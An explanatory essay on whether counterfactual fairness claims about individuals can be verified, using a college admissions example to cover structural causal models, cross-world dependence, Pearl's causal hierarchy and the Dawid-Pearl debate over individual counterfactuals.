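# Whether counterfactual fairness judgements about individuals can be empirically verified

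## What a counterfactual fairness judgement says about one person

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job or a place at a college. A decision meets the standard if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, for example another race or the other sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues named the standard and defined it mathematically in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Nobody ever sees the same person as a member of both groups, so researchers dispute whether evidence can show that such a judgement is true or false. Much of the dispute is about what exactly the judgement claims.

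A college receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and all the applicants take the same test. In group 0, 600 applicants pass, and in group 1, 400 pass. The college accepts everyone who passes and rejects everyone else, without looking at group membership. One of the 600 rejected applicants from group 1 asks whether the college would have accepted her if she had been in group 0.

Her question is about one person, but the pass rates of 60% and 40% describe two sets of different people. The college rejects everyone who fails the test, and she failed, so her question isn't about how the college read her file. If her group made a difference to her, it did so earlier, for example through her schooling or the content of the test.

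### Potential outcomes and causal models

Let $A$ be the protected attribute, the group membership that should not affect the decision. For her, $A = 1$. Let $X$ be the features, the information about a person that the college records and uses in the decision. Here the only feature is the test result, so $X = 1$ for a pass and $X = 0$ for a fail. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the decision. Since the college accepts whoever passes, $\hat{Y} = X$.

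Each applicant has two potential outcomes: $X_0$, the result as a member of group 0, and $X_1$, the result as a member of group 1. The applicant is in group 1 and failed, so her $X_1$ is 0. She wants to know whether her $X_0$ is 1. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a woman in the same position whom an employer has turned down. Her potential outcome as a woman is known, but someone would have to go back in time and change her sex to observe the other one.

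Any claim about the missing outcome requires an account of how test results come about. A structural causal model provides one through a set of equations that produce each variable from its causes and an unobserved error term. The error term covers everything else that determines a given person's result, such as preparation, sleep and luck on the day. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) treats a "unit", a person at a particular instant, as one setting of these background factors. That setting and the equations together determine every other variable. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant, much as an experimenter assigns a treatment, and the remaining equations then give the potential outcomes.

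Here is one model of the college's test. Every applicant has an error term $U$, a number between 0 and 1, spread evenly in both groups. One can think of it as preparation. Members of group 0 pass if $U$ is above 0.4, while members of group 1 face some extra obstacle and pass only if $U$ is above 0.6. The model reproduces the observed pass rates, and it also fills in both potential outcomes for every member of group 1:

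| Error term $U$ | Members of group 1 | Result in group 1 ($X_1$) | Result in group 0 ($X_0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 400 | fail | fail |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | fail | pass |
| 0.6 to 1 | 400 | pass | pass |

This model is used here to show how the definition works. Other models that fit the same counts give a different answer for the applicant.

### The definition and the three steps

Kusner and colleagues call a decision rule counterfactually fair if, for every record $x$, every group $a$, every alternative group $a'$ and every possible decision $y$,

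$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid X = x,\ A = a) \quad \text{equals} \quad P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid X = x,\ A = a).$$

The subscript on $\hat{Y}$ gives the group to which $A$ is set, as it does in $X_0$ and $X_1$. Both sides concern the same people, members of group $a$ with record $x$. The left side is the distribution of decisions they get with their group as it is. The right side is the distribution they would get if their group were $a'$ and everything that depends on group had changed accordingly. The rule is fair if the two distributions match.

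Computing the right-hand side for the rejected applicant takes three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the error term. She is in group 1 and failed, so her $U$ is at most 0.6. Nothing in her file narrows it further, so it could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.6 with equal probability.
2. Change $A$. Set her group to 0, which lowers the pass mark from 0.6 to 0.4. What step 1 established about $U$ carries over untouched.
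3. Recompute. She now passes if her $U$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is a third of the range.

Her probability of acceptance is 0 on the left-hand side of the definition and 1/3 on the right-hand side. The college's rule is therefore not counterfactually fair under this model, even though the college never looks at group membership. The rule also violates the definition for accepted members of group 0, a third of whom would have failed the test had they been in group 1.

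Kusner and colleagues prove that a rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of $A$, that is, variables that $A$ does not influence directly or through other variables. Step 2 changes only $A$ and its descendants, so non-descendants keep the same distribution, and so does any decision that depends on them alone. In the example, the test result is a descendant of $A$, so this guarantee does not cover a rule that uses it. The college could instead admit by lottery. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), one of Kusner's co-authors, accepts that a coin flip satisfies the definition, however badly it predicts. Accepting everyone whose $U$ is above 0.5 would also be counterfactually fair, but the college cannot observe $U$.

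In practice, the second route means estimating the error term. Kusner and colleagues tried this on survey data covering 21,790 American law students. They judged that race and sex affected both entrance scores and earlier grades, so they could not use any recorded feature directly. Instead, they inferred hidden quantities from the scores and used those to predict first-year grades. The typical prediction error was 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex, and rose to 0.929 or 0.918 with the inferred quantities, depending on how much they assumed.

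Using only non-descendants of $A$ is sufficient for counterfactual fairness but not necessary. A rule may also use a descendant of $A$ if the influence of $A$ cancels out, and it may have to use $A$ itself to cancel it. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars, while members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let $X = \alpha A + \beta U$ be the preference for red cars and $Y = \gamma U$ the accident rate, where $A$ is race and $U$ is aggression. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone overcharges the group. An insurer that fits a linear regression on both colour and race predicts $\frac{\gamma}{\beta}(X - \alpha A)$, which equals $\gamma U$ because the race term subtracts the effect of race on colour preference.

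### Evidence about a person, or a file held fixed

The expression $X = x$ in the definition means that step 1 uses the test result as evidence about the applicant. Step 3 then replaces that result, so the expression is not an instruction to keep the result and change only the group, though it can look like one. Loftus and colleagues describe this conditioning as extracting information from the individual to learn the background variables. The definition in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) explicitly holds the error term fixed, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) states that the features take newly calculated values once the attribute changes.

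A different reading is widespread. *Fairness*, a module in Google's machine learning course, illustrates the concept with two identically qualified college candidates, one from the majority and one from the minority. The model satisfies counterfactual fairness for that pair if it accepts both or rejects both. Google's glossary for developers likewise compares one individual with another who is identical except for the sensitive attributes.

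The college in the example fully meets that criterion, since it rejects everyone who failed the test, whichever group they belong to. The rejected applicant would get the answer "no" without anyone examining how her group affected her test result, because the comparison assumes she would also have failed in group 0.

The two readings can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose membership of group 1 lowers an applicant's test score by ten points, so that the score is $U - 10A$. Two applicants both score 60. The one from group 0 has a $U$ of 60 and the one from group 1 has a $U$ of 70. A college that ranks applicants by $U$ prefers the second. This is unfair on Google's reading, because the two files differ only in group. It is fair on the causal definition, because moving either applicant to the other group would not change that applicant's $U$ or the ranking. A college that ranks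 by raw score is fair on Google's reading and unfair on the causal definition. Silva objects to comparing people at the same $x$ because a person will not in general have the same features under both values of $A$, so the comparison is between two sets of people who happen to coincide at $x$.

Even specialist writing mixes causal and non-causal readings of counterfactual fairness. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) ties the concept to structural causal models, but lists as a variant a score that counts how many people's predicted labels would change if their demographic information changed and all other factors stayed fixed. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) considers whether a 27-year-old man's 60% chance of a loan would have been the same had he been a woman. If the test ignores the connections between gender and the other information about him,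 counterfactual fairness becomes indistinguishable from individual fairness, the older requirement that similar people receive similar decisions. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) calls the causal alternative "fairness given the difference", meaning that features clearly influenced by the attribute should change when it does.

The simpler reading, which holds the file fixed, is appealing because it needs no causal model. Google recommends it for datasets in which only a few people have a recorded group. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, matches applicants on merit to check whether a model's explanations are consistent across groups, because accurate causal graphs are hard to build. Attribute-swap tests hold the file fixed to check whether the decision-maker reacts to the attribute itself, which is useful to know but doesn't answer the rejected applicant's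 question.

### One person, everyone with the same record, and the group

Three different claims can hide behind the sentence "she would have been accepted in group 0".

The narrowest claim is about her alone. Under the model above, she has some definite value of $U$, and the claim is true if that value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and false if it is lower. A wider claim is about everyone who shares her record. Of the 600 rejected members of group 1, 200 would have passed in group 0, which gives the probability of 1/3. A still wider claim is about the group average. The pass rate would be 60% if everyone were in group 0 and 40% if everyone were in group 1.

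Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, show how these fit together. The difference for a record is an average of the differences for single units, weighted by how probable each unit is given the record:

$$\sum_u \left[\, y_a(u) - y_{a'}(u) \,\right] P(u \mid x, a).$$

If no individual's outcome would change, this average is zero for every record, and the group average is zero too. But zero averages do not show that no one's outcome would change, because gains and losses can offset each other. In an extreme case from Loftus and colleagues, half the population has $U = 1$ and receives the decision $A$, and the other half has $U = 0$ and receives $1 - A$. Setting everyone's group to 0 or to 1 produces the same 50% acceptance rate, yet every person would get the opposite decision in the other group. This is why the original authors required more than equal averages.

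The 2017 paper's definition conditions on a record, so it belongs to the middle level. Plečko and Bareinboim complain that the paper's notation and wording shift between a claim about units and a claim about probabilities. Silva replies that the definition is individual in substance, and that the two claims differ only in "essentially useless scenarios", where the decision depends on a separate source of noise in each world.

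Silva's argument is stronger for a fixed rule like the college's. Everyone with the applicant's record was rejected, so a change of group could only turn rejections into acceptances, and there would be no losses to offset these gains. The definition therefore holds for her record only if practically nobody with that record would have been accepted in the other group. Gains and losses can offset each other only when the decision-maker treats identical files differently, as an interviewer who accepts half of them does.

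A finding that the rule is fair for the applicant's record would show that she would have been rejected anyway, but a finding that it is unfair would not settle whether she would have been. Under the model, the rule is unfair for her record, yet the odds are still two to one that she herself would have failed in either group.

A finding of "no difference" for one person also doesn't rule out discrimination, because the definition adds together every route by which $A$ affects the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company where women perform one unit better than men and a biased executive pays men one unit more. Each woman earns exactly what she would have earned as a man, so the criterion is satisfied even though the executive discriminates. Silva answers that the definition was meant for designing predictions rather than auditing salaries already set, and that path-specific versions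 exist for cases where only some routes are acceptable. The standard illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Loftus and colleagues give the admission rates as 34.6% for women and 44.3% for men, although individual departments admitted women and men at about the same rate and women applied more often to the selective ones. Whether sex made an unfair difference there depends partly on whether one regards the choice of department as free, which is a judgement one cannot derive from a causal model.

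### What "verified" could mean

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so nobody can directly check a claim about a cause's effect on that person. This problem predates the fairness literature, and Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named it the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, if a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, nobody can observe the score the pupil would have got on the standard one.

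Holland put the stress on the word "observe", because he did not think that causal knowledge was impossible. He saw two ways round the problem, both of which rest on untestable assumptions. One is to assume that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch believes they know what the room would have looked like otherwise, because they assume it would have stayed as it was a moment before. The other is to study many units and settle for an average effect. For the rejected applicant the first would require a trustworthy stand-in for herself in group 0, and the second yields the group average, which is not what she asked about. (Holland also denied that race or gender can be a cause in his sense at all, which is a separate objection.)

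If verifying a counterfactual judgement means directly observing that it is true, the judgement about the applicant cannot be verified, because no investigation could uncover her $X_0$. "Verifying" could also have three weaker meanings.

A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Makhlouf and colleagues count a quantity as not identified if two models share the same causal graph and the same observed probabilities but give it different values. Whether a claim is identified depends heavily on the assumptions. The figure of 1/3 follows from the full equations of the college model. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, given only the causal graph and observational data, neither the claim about a unit nor the claim about a record is identified in general once the attribute works through an intermediate variable such as a test result. This holds even without unmeasured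 confounding, which means that no two variables in the model have an unrecorded common cause.

The judgement may instead belong to a model that people have tested and not refuted. The college model predicts a 40% pass rate in group 1, and if 55% of that group passed in the next large intake from the same population, someone would have to revise the model. Kusner and colleagues defend their models in roughly these terms. They concede that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. Once a model has passed tests of its testable implications, they regard the rest of it as conjecture, "provisional" and open to revision if, for instance, someone later measures a previously hidden factor.

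Finally, the data may only bound the answer, giving the smallest and largest values that they and the assumptions allow. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, 2025) starts from the premise that the target quantity is often not identified, and derives such ranges with respect to race, age and sex for COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending. A range can be enough to show that a rule fails the definition. If the lowest admissible probability that people with the applicant's record would have passed in group 0 were above zero, the college's rule would fail under every model consistent with the data and assumptions, but the applicant would still not know whether she herself would have passed.

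## Why two causal models can fit all the data and disagree about a person

The rejected applicant's one-in-three chance of passing in group 0 comes from one model of the college's test. Another model predicts the same pass rates but implies that she would certainly have passed. No amount of data on applicants' groups and results can show which model is right.

### Two models of the same test

Both models give every applicant an error term $U$, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each group. In both, an applicant passes as a member of group 0 if $U$ is below 0.6. The models differ only in the rule for group 1:

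- In the aligned model, an applicant passes as a member of group 1 if $U$ is below 0.4.
- In the reversed model, an applicant passes as a member of group 1 if $U$ is at least 0.6.

The aligned model is the one that gave the figure of 1/3, with the scale flipped so that low values of $U$ are good. In the reversed model, $U$ could run from people who learn best by drill to people who learn best by discussion, with the two groups attending schools that use opposite methods. Someone who would do well in one group's schools would then struggle in the other's.

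Among 1,000 members of group 1, the potential outcomes pair up as follows:

| Result in group 0 ($X_0$) | Result in group 1 ($X_1$) | Aligned model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | 400 | 0 |
| pass | fail | 200 | 600 |
| fail | pass | 0 | 400 |
| fail | fail | 400 | 0 |

A survey records each applicant's actual group and result, so it shows $X_0$ for members of group 0 and $X_1$ for members of group 1. Under both models, 60% of group 0 pass, because $U$ is below 0.6 for 60% of people. Both models also have 40% of group 1 passing, but these are the people with $U$ below 0.4 under the aligned model and those with $U$ of at least 0.6 under the reversed model. The expected findings of any survey of groups and results are therefore the same under either model.

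Experiments don't help either. If someone could assign people to groups at birth by tossing a coin, 60% of those in group 0 and 40% of those in group 1 would pass, again under both models. Using a biased coin, putting everyone in the same group or repeating the trial on a new generation would still reveal only one potential outcome per person. Moving a person to the other group and testing her again would not reveal the missing outcome. A unit, as Loftus and colleagues use the word, is a person at a particular instant, so the second test would involve a different unit. Treating the two as the same unit is itself an untestable assumption.

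The applicant is one of the 600 members of group 1 who failed. Under the aligned model, her probability of passing in group 0 is 1/3, as before. Under the reversed model, all 600 would have passed in group 0, so her probability is 1. The models also disagree about the 400 members of group 1 who passed. In group 0, all of them would have passed under the aligned model, but none would have under the reversed model.

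### Cross-world dependence

The models have the same number of passes in each group but pair the results differently. In the aligned model, people who would do well under one value of $A$ would also do well under the other, while in the reversed model they would do badly. This relationship between a person's potential outcomes under different values of $A$ is called cross-world dependence.

$U$ and $1 - U$ are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, so replacing $U$ with $1 - U$ in the rule for group 1 changes which people pass but not how many. More generally, Loftus and colleagues point out that different structural equations can have the same interventional distributions and still imply different joint distributions over the counterfactuals. Calculating an average effect, such as the 20-point difference between the groups, requires only the separate distributions of $X_0$ and $X_1$. Models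 that specify only these are sometimes called single-world models. Loftus and colleagues argue that a non-trivial claim about fairness to an individual requires a cross-world model, which also specifies the joint distribution of $X_0$ and $X_1$.

There are also many models between these two. Let $q$ be the share of people who would pass in either group. The applicant's probability of passing in group 0 is then

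$$P(X_0 = 1 \mid A = 1, X = 0) = \frac{0.6 - q}{0.6},$$

where $q$ can be anything from 0 (the reversed model) to 0.4 (the aligned model). If the two potential outcomes are independent, $q$ is 0.24 and her probability is 60%, the ordinary pass rate of group 0. Her failure in group 1 would then carry no information about how she would have done in group 0. A general formula gives the corresponding range for any pair of pass rates.

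The college's rule violates counterfactual fairness throughout this range, because the unequal pass rates keep the applicant's probability above zero. If half of each group passed, the data would not even settle whether the rule is fair. It would be fair under an aligned model, where nobody's result depends on group, but unfair under a reversed model, where everybody's does.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical version of this case. A randomised trial finds that the recovery rate is 50% both with and without a treatment. Patient S took the treatment and died. In one model, recovery depends only on a hidden factor, and S would have died anyway. In the other, the treatment saves everyone with one value of that factor and kills everyone with the other value, so S would have survived without it. Both models predict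 the same results for every survey and trial, but only the second implies that the treatment caused S's death.

The problem also arises when outcomes are numbers rather than passes and fails. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes a hypothetical randomised trial in which patients receive different doses of a drug. Average health is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, with the same spread around each average. Alice took dose 4 and had a health score of 5. Two causal models reproduce the trial results exactly but disagree about how she would have scored at dose 6. Her score would have been about 6.9 under the model in which patients keep their rank from one dose to the other, and about 12.6 under the model in which the ranks reverse.

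Analysts often write an outcome as an average plus an error term, and use the same error term whatever the treatment. De Lara's example shows that this imposes rank preservation, an easily missed assumption that a person would hold the same rank in the other group as in their own. If a test score has the form $U - 10A$, someone who scored 60 in group 1 would certainly have scored 70 in group 0. De Lara considers such a choice arbitrary and unfalsifiable, and proposes models in which analysts specify the cross-world dependence separately from the part that experiments can check.

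### Pearl's hierarchy

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which for the college look like this:

| Level | Question | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | What share of group 1 passes? | $P(X = 1 \mid A = 1)$ |
| Interventional | What share would pass if everyone were in group 0? | $P(X_0 = 1)$ |
| Counterfactual | What share of the rejected members of group 1 would have passed in group 0? | $P(X_0 = 1 \mid A = 1, X = 0)$ |

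An interventional expression describes one world at a time. The counterfactual expression in the last row combines two worlds, because the recorded failure is a result in group 1 and $X_0$ is a result in group 0. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes the levels in terms of potential outcomes. Moving from interventions to counterfactuals then means moving from the distribution of each potential outcome to their joint distribution.

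Anyone who can answer the questions at one level can answer those below it, but the reverse is not generally true. Surveys alone do not show what an intervention would do, and experiments do not show how past events would have turned out under different conditions. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a drug trial, which nobody can rerun on the people who took the drug to see how they would have done without it.

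Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher level of the causal hierarchy "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches the true model at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. In their causal hierarchy theorem, they prove that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over the possible models has a collapse with probability zero.

The proof uses small changes that cancel out in the averages. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an example that can be restated for a college with a 50% pass rate in both groups. In the first model, half of the applicants would pass in either group and the other half would fail in either. In the second, a small share of those who always passed would now fail in group 1, and an equal share of those who always failed would now pass in group 1. Both pass rates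 are still 50%, but group membership now affects whether some people pass. Because the share can be arbitrarily small, no experiment on groups and results could establish that it is exactly zero.

The theorem has exceptions. If everyone in group 0 passed and everyone in group 1 failed, there would be only one way to pair the results, and the applicant would certainly have passed in group 0. Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar case, in which the outcome always equals its cause. Near such cases the levels remain distinct, but the difference may not matter much, and the theorem does not measure its size. With pass rates of 99% and 1%, the applicant's probability of passing in group 0 would lie between about 99% and 100%, whatever the cross-world dependence.

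The theorem rules out moving up a level without assumptions. It does not prove that causal inference is impossible in general, a reading that Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly reject. Much of their chapter concerns assumptions that allow researchers to move up, such as a causal diagram, a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects.

Ibeling and Icard prove that those assumptions cannot be verified if they are strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual inferences, even with results from every conceivable experiment. They count an assumption as verifiable if some series of statistical tests is sure to accept it in the limit of infinite data when it is true, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed level. Assumptions that fail this standard may still be refutable. For example, one could assume that moving from group 1 to group 0 never turns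 a pass into a fail. An ideal experiment in which group 1 had the higher pass rate would show that this is false, but a higher pass rate in group 0 would not show that it is true.

### Which counterfactuals experiments can settle

Some counterfactual questions can be answered with experiments. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, identify which ones, assuming the investigator knows the causal diagram and the results of all possible experiments. Their algorithm either expresses the counterfactual probability in terms of experimental results or reports failure. They prove that when it fails, no other method can succeed with the same information.

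Roughly, the algorithm fails when a question involves two conflicting values of one variable and the outcomes that depend on those values share unobserved factors. The applicant's question is the simplest case. Her group must be 1 for her actual failure and 0 for the result she asks about, and the same error term affects both results.

A similar question about her whole group has an answer. The pass rate if everyone were in group 0 is a weighted average over the people who are actually in each group:

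$$P(X_0 = 1) = P(A=0)\,P(X_0 = 1 \mid A = 0) + P(A=1)\,P(X_0 = 1 \mid A = 1).$$

An ideal experiment gives the left-hand side, which is 0.6 for the college. A survey gives the share of people in each group, which is one half, and the pass rate among actual members of group 0, which is also 0.6. Only the last term is unknown, and solving for it gives 0.6. So 60% of the actual members of group 1 would have passed had they been in group 0, compared with the 40% who did pass. This counterfactual claim about real people holds under both the aligned and the reversed model. With three or more groups, the equation has several unknowns, and Shpitser and Pearl show that the answer then depends on the diagram.

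The applicant's question cannot be answered from the data because it is conditional on her own test result. Among members of group 1 who failed, the answer depends on the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes.

Shpitser and Pearl add that every counterfactual can be answered in a linear model, so anyone who can justify linearity can also answer the applicant's question. Linearity is hard to justify because a linear model with a shared error term also assumes rank preservation. An experiment could confirm that the average score falls by ten points in group 1 without showing that each person's score would fall by ten. Later work has found some counterfactual distributions that experimenters can sample directly, and *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* derives the limit of what one can infer from them.

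### The measures behind counterfactual fairness

*Causal Fairness Analysis*, by Plečko and Bareinboim, shows that observational data and the causal diagram do not identify the claim about a unit or the claim about a record, even without unmeasured confounding. This is again due to cross-world dependence, since both claims depend on the joint distribution of two potential outcomes that are never observed together. The only exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a diagram with no path from the attribute to the outcome.

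Their example is the company where women perform better than men and a biased executive pays men more. Let $A$ be 1 for men and 0 for women, $W$ performance and $Y$ salary. In the original model,

$$W = -A + U_W, \qquad Y = A + W + U_Y,$$

and the two effects cancel, so every woman earns what she would have earned as a man. The alternative model changes only the sign of the error term in men's performance:

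$$W = -A + (-1)^A\, U_W.$$

Because $U_W$ follows a bell curve centred on zero, flipping its sign leaves the distribution of men's performance unchanged. The two models have the same diagram and produce the same data. But in the alternative model, a woman who performs one unit better than the average woman would, as a man, have performed one unit worse than the average man and earned two units less. Her salary therefore satisfies counterfactual fairness in the original model but violates it in the alternative. An experiment that assigned sex at random would not distinguish the models either, because average performance and pay for each sex are the same in both.

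The same work shows that, given a known diagram of the kind it covers, an analyst can compute the average effect on the whole population, on one group, or on people who share a characteristic that the attribute does not influence. The analyst can no longer compute the effect after conditioning on something the attribute does influence, such as performance or a test result, and this is the information that makes a judgement personal.

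Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that checking counterfactual fairness requires the complete structural model, which they say could mean reading decision-makers' minds or accessing companies' internal systems. Access is less of an obstacle for the college, because its rule is public. But the aligned and reversed models differ in how group membership affected the applicant's test result, which can't be learned from the rule.

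### Sampling error, confounding and cross-world dependence

It is easy to run together three separate reasons why the answer about the applicant is uncertain, although they have different remedies.

Sampling error comes from observing a limited number of people. With 1,000 applicants from group 1, an observed pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. With 100,000 applicants, the margin falls to about 0.3 points, and enough data can make it arbitrarily small.

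Unmeasured confounding does not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose that people in one district are more likely to belong to group 0, and that the district also has better schools for all its residents. Part of the 20-point gap between the groups would then reflect the district. An ideal experiment would remove this problem by assigning group membership with a coin toss, which is unrelated to where people live. If the experiment produced pass rates of 55% and 45%, group membership would account for only half of the original gap. Confounding is a realistic concern in two datasets that fairness researchers often use. Plečko and Bareinboim tested both and found that race is associated with age and sex in the COMPAS data, and that sex is associated with age and race in the Adult data. Neither dataset records the possible common causes of these associations.

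Even an ideal experiment on infinitely many people would not reveal cross-world dependence. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) proves a general version of this. Even if there is no unmeasured confounding and every kind of person has some chance of receiving either treatment, two populations can produce identical data but differ in how their potential outcomes are related. The correct prediction of what would have happened under the other treatment to someone with a known outcome can therefore differ between the two populations.

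Assuming no unmeasured confounding therefore does not answer the applicant's question, since the aligned and reversed models both satisfy that assumption. Collecting more data could even mislead an analyst who uses the aligned model when the reversed one is true, because the estimate would converge on 1/3 instead of the correct answer, 1.

Information about the error term can help distinguish the models. Suppose the college discovers a trait, unaffected by group membership, that marks exactly the applicants whose $U$ is below 0.5. Among members of group 1 with this trait, 80% pass under the aligned model and none pass under the reversed one, so the college could use its records to rule out at least one model.

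If 80% did pass, the figure of 1/3 would follow from the data. Everyone in group 0 with the trait passes, so the 100 members of group 1 who have the trait and failed would all have passed in group 0. All 500 members of group 1 without the trait failed, and 100 of them would have passed in group 0, because a fifth of the people without the trait pass there. In total, 200 of the 600 who failed would have passed. Real traits seldom determine outcomes this completely. If, among people who share a trait, some pass and some fail in each group, one can build an aligned and a reversed model for them too.

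## The view that individual counterfactuals are not empirical claims

The aligned and reversed models make the same predictions for every survey and experiment on applicants' groups and results, but differ on whether the rejected applicant would have passed in group 0. The statistician Philip Dawid sees such differences as a reason to doubt the question. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he argues that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise or test modelling assumptions about it, even though conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

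### Dawid's case

Dawid's standard example is a headache. Someone deciding whether to take aspirin needs to know how long the headache is likely to last with aspirin and how long without it. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, writes these two distributions as $P_1$ and $P_0$. If $L(y)$ measures how bad a headache of length $y$ is, the person should take aspirin when

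$$E_{P_1}[L(Y)] < E_{P_0}[L(Y)].$$

A randomised trial provides both outcome distributions, one from the people who took aspirin and one from the people who didn't. The calculation never pairs two outcomes for the same person, so the relationship between them doesn't affect the decision.

An analyst who works with potential outcomes adds such a pair, and with it a correlation, $\rho$, that no data can reveal. Liu (2008), in *A Review of Causal Inference*, goes through Dawid's illustration, in which person $u$ has the following outcome under treatment $i$:

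$$Y_i(u) = \theta_i + \beta(u) + \gamma_i(u).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the average outcome under treatment $i$, $\beta(u)$ is a personal component that stays the same under both treatments, and $\gamma_i(u)$ is a personal component specific to treatment $i$. We can estimate the total variance $\phi$ from data, but not how it divides between $\beta$, with variance $\rho\phi$, and $\gamma_i$, with variance $(1-\rho)\phi$. Two analysts could therefore fit any trial equally well even if one put all the variance in $\beta$, so that the treatment has the same effect on everybody, and the other put it all in $\gamma_i$, so that individual effects vary with variance $2\phi$.

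Dawid judges such cases by what he calls Jeffreys's law: if observation cannot distinguish two models, they should lead to the same inferences. The two analysts agree about the average effect, $\theta_1 - \theta_0$, but disagree about how much the effect varies between people, so only the inference about the average is acceptable. By the same standard, Dawid could accept that the college's pass rate would be 60% if everyone were in group 0, but not that the applicant's probability is 1/3.

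The law also excludes some facts about whole populations. Dawid (2020), in *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, points out that a trial can reveal the average difference between two potential outcomes but not their average ratio. Suppose half of all headaches last one hour and half last two, with or without aspirin. If aspirin has no effect on anyone, the average ratio is 1. If it doubles the short headaches and halves the long ones, the average ratio is 1.25. The average difference is zero in both cases.

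Dawid also objects to what he calls fatalism. Potential outcomes treat a person's response to each treatment as an attribute fixed before anyone applies the treatment. In his approach, chance can still affect the headache after the person has swallowed the aspirin, so there need not be any fact about how that headache would have gone without the aspirin. He calls a table that lists both outcomes for every person a "metaphysical array".

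That description is too sweeping. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Dawid is right about the joint distribution of the potential outcomes but wrong about their separate distributions, which have testable consequences. An experiment could refute the totals in such a table, but usually not how it pairs the outcomes.

### Pearl's reply

The journal published Dawid's paper with comments from other statisticians, some of whom attacked its philosophy. Casella and Schwartz, whom Liu quotes, associated it with logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement outside logic and mathematics is meaningful only if observation could verify or falsify it. Philosophers had abandoned that doctrine decades earlier. Dawid replied that he hoped readers would judge his arguments on their merits, not on whether they were fashionable. Shafer agreed with his main point, that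 a quantity should have a probability only if someone could observe it at least in principle, but saw no harm in using counterfactual variables as a mathematical convenience.

In his comment *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000), Pearl argues that counterfactuals are testable because they are shorthand for ordinary scientific predictions. For example, Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different. An experimenter cannot pass two different currents through the resistor at once, but can test the prediction by changing the current and measuring the voltage again.

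Pearl treats aspirin the same way. When someone asks whether aspirin cured their headache, the relevant quantity is the probability that the headache would have persisted without it. He interprets this as the probability that the person will benefit from aspirin at the next headache, given what happened at the last one. Researchers can test that prediction by following people through several headaches, provided the people's characteristics stay the same.

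Pearl also presents Dawid with a dilemma. If conclusions about counterfactuals have no practical consequences, the untestable assumptions behind them do no harm. If they do have consequences, people can test the assumptions by checking whether the resulting decisions were correct. But some decisions are never checked in this way. Suppose a tribunal accepts the reversed model and awards the applicant compensation. The award matters to her and to the college, yet nothing that happens afterwards will show whether she would have passed in group 0.

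Pearl's defence of potential outcomes as a tool is more persuasive. His "pragmatic empiricist" insists on testable questions but allows theories to contain whatever is useful, much as accountants use negative numbers without seeing a negative quantity. Dawid answered that he had not yet seen the advantages, and that such models make it too easy to draw conclusions from arbitrary choices. Pearl still requires the question to be testable, so his case for questions like the applicant's depends on the repeated trial.

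### Repeated trials and lifelong attributes

Suppose a trial finds that headaches go away in 60% of patients who take aspirin and 40% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, aspirin might help 200 and make no difference to the rest, or it might help 600 and prevent recovery in the other 400. We cannot tell from the trial which is true, for the same reason that the college cannot choose between the aligned and reversed models.

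A second round can distinguish these possibilities if every patient responds the same way each time. The researchers take the patients who recovered with aspirin and give them nothing for their next headache. The headache persists in a third of them if aspirin helps 200 patients, and in all of them if it helps 600. So Pearl is right that a sequence of experiments may be able to test a counterfactual that a single experiment cannot.

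The test relies on two conditions that Liu describes. The patient's response must not depend on when they take the treatment, and earlier doses must not affect later responses. Repeating the treatment can show that these conditions fail, for example when a patient recovers with aspirin on Monday but not on Friday.

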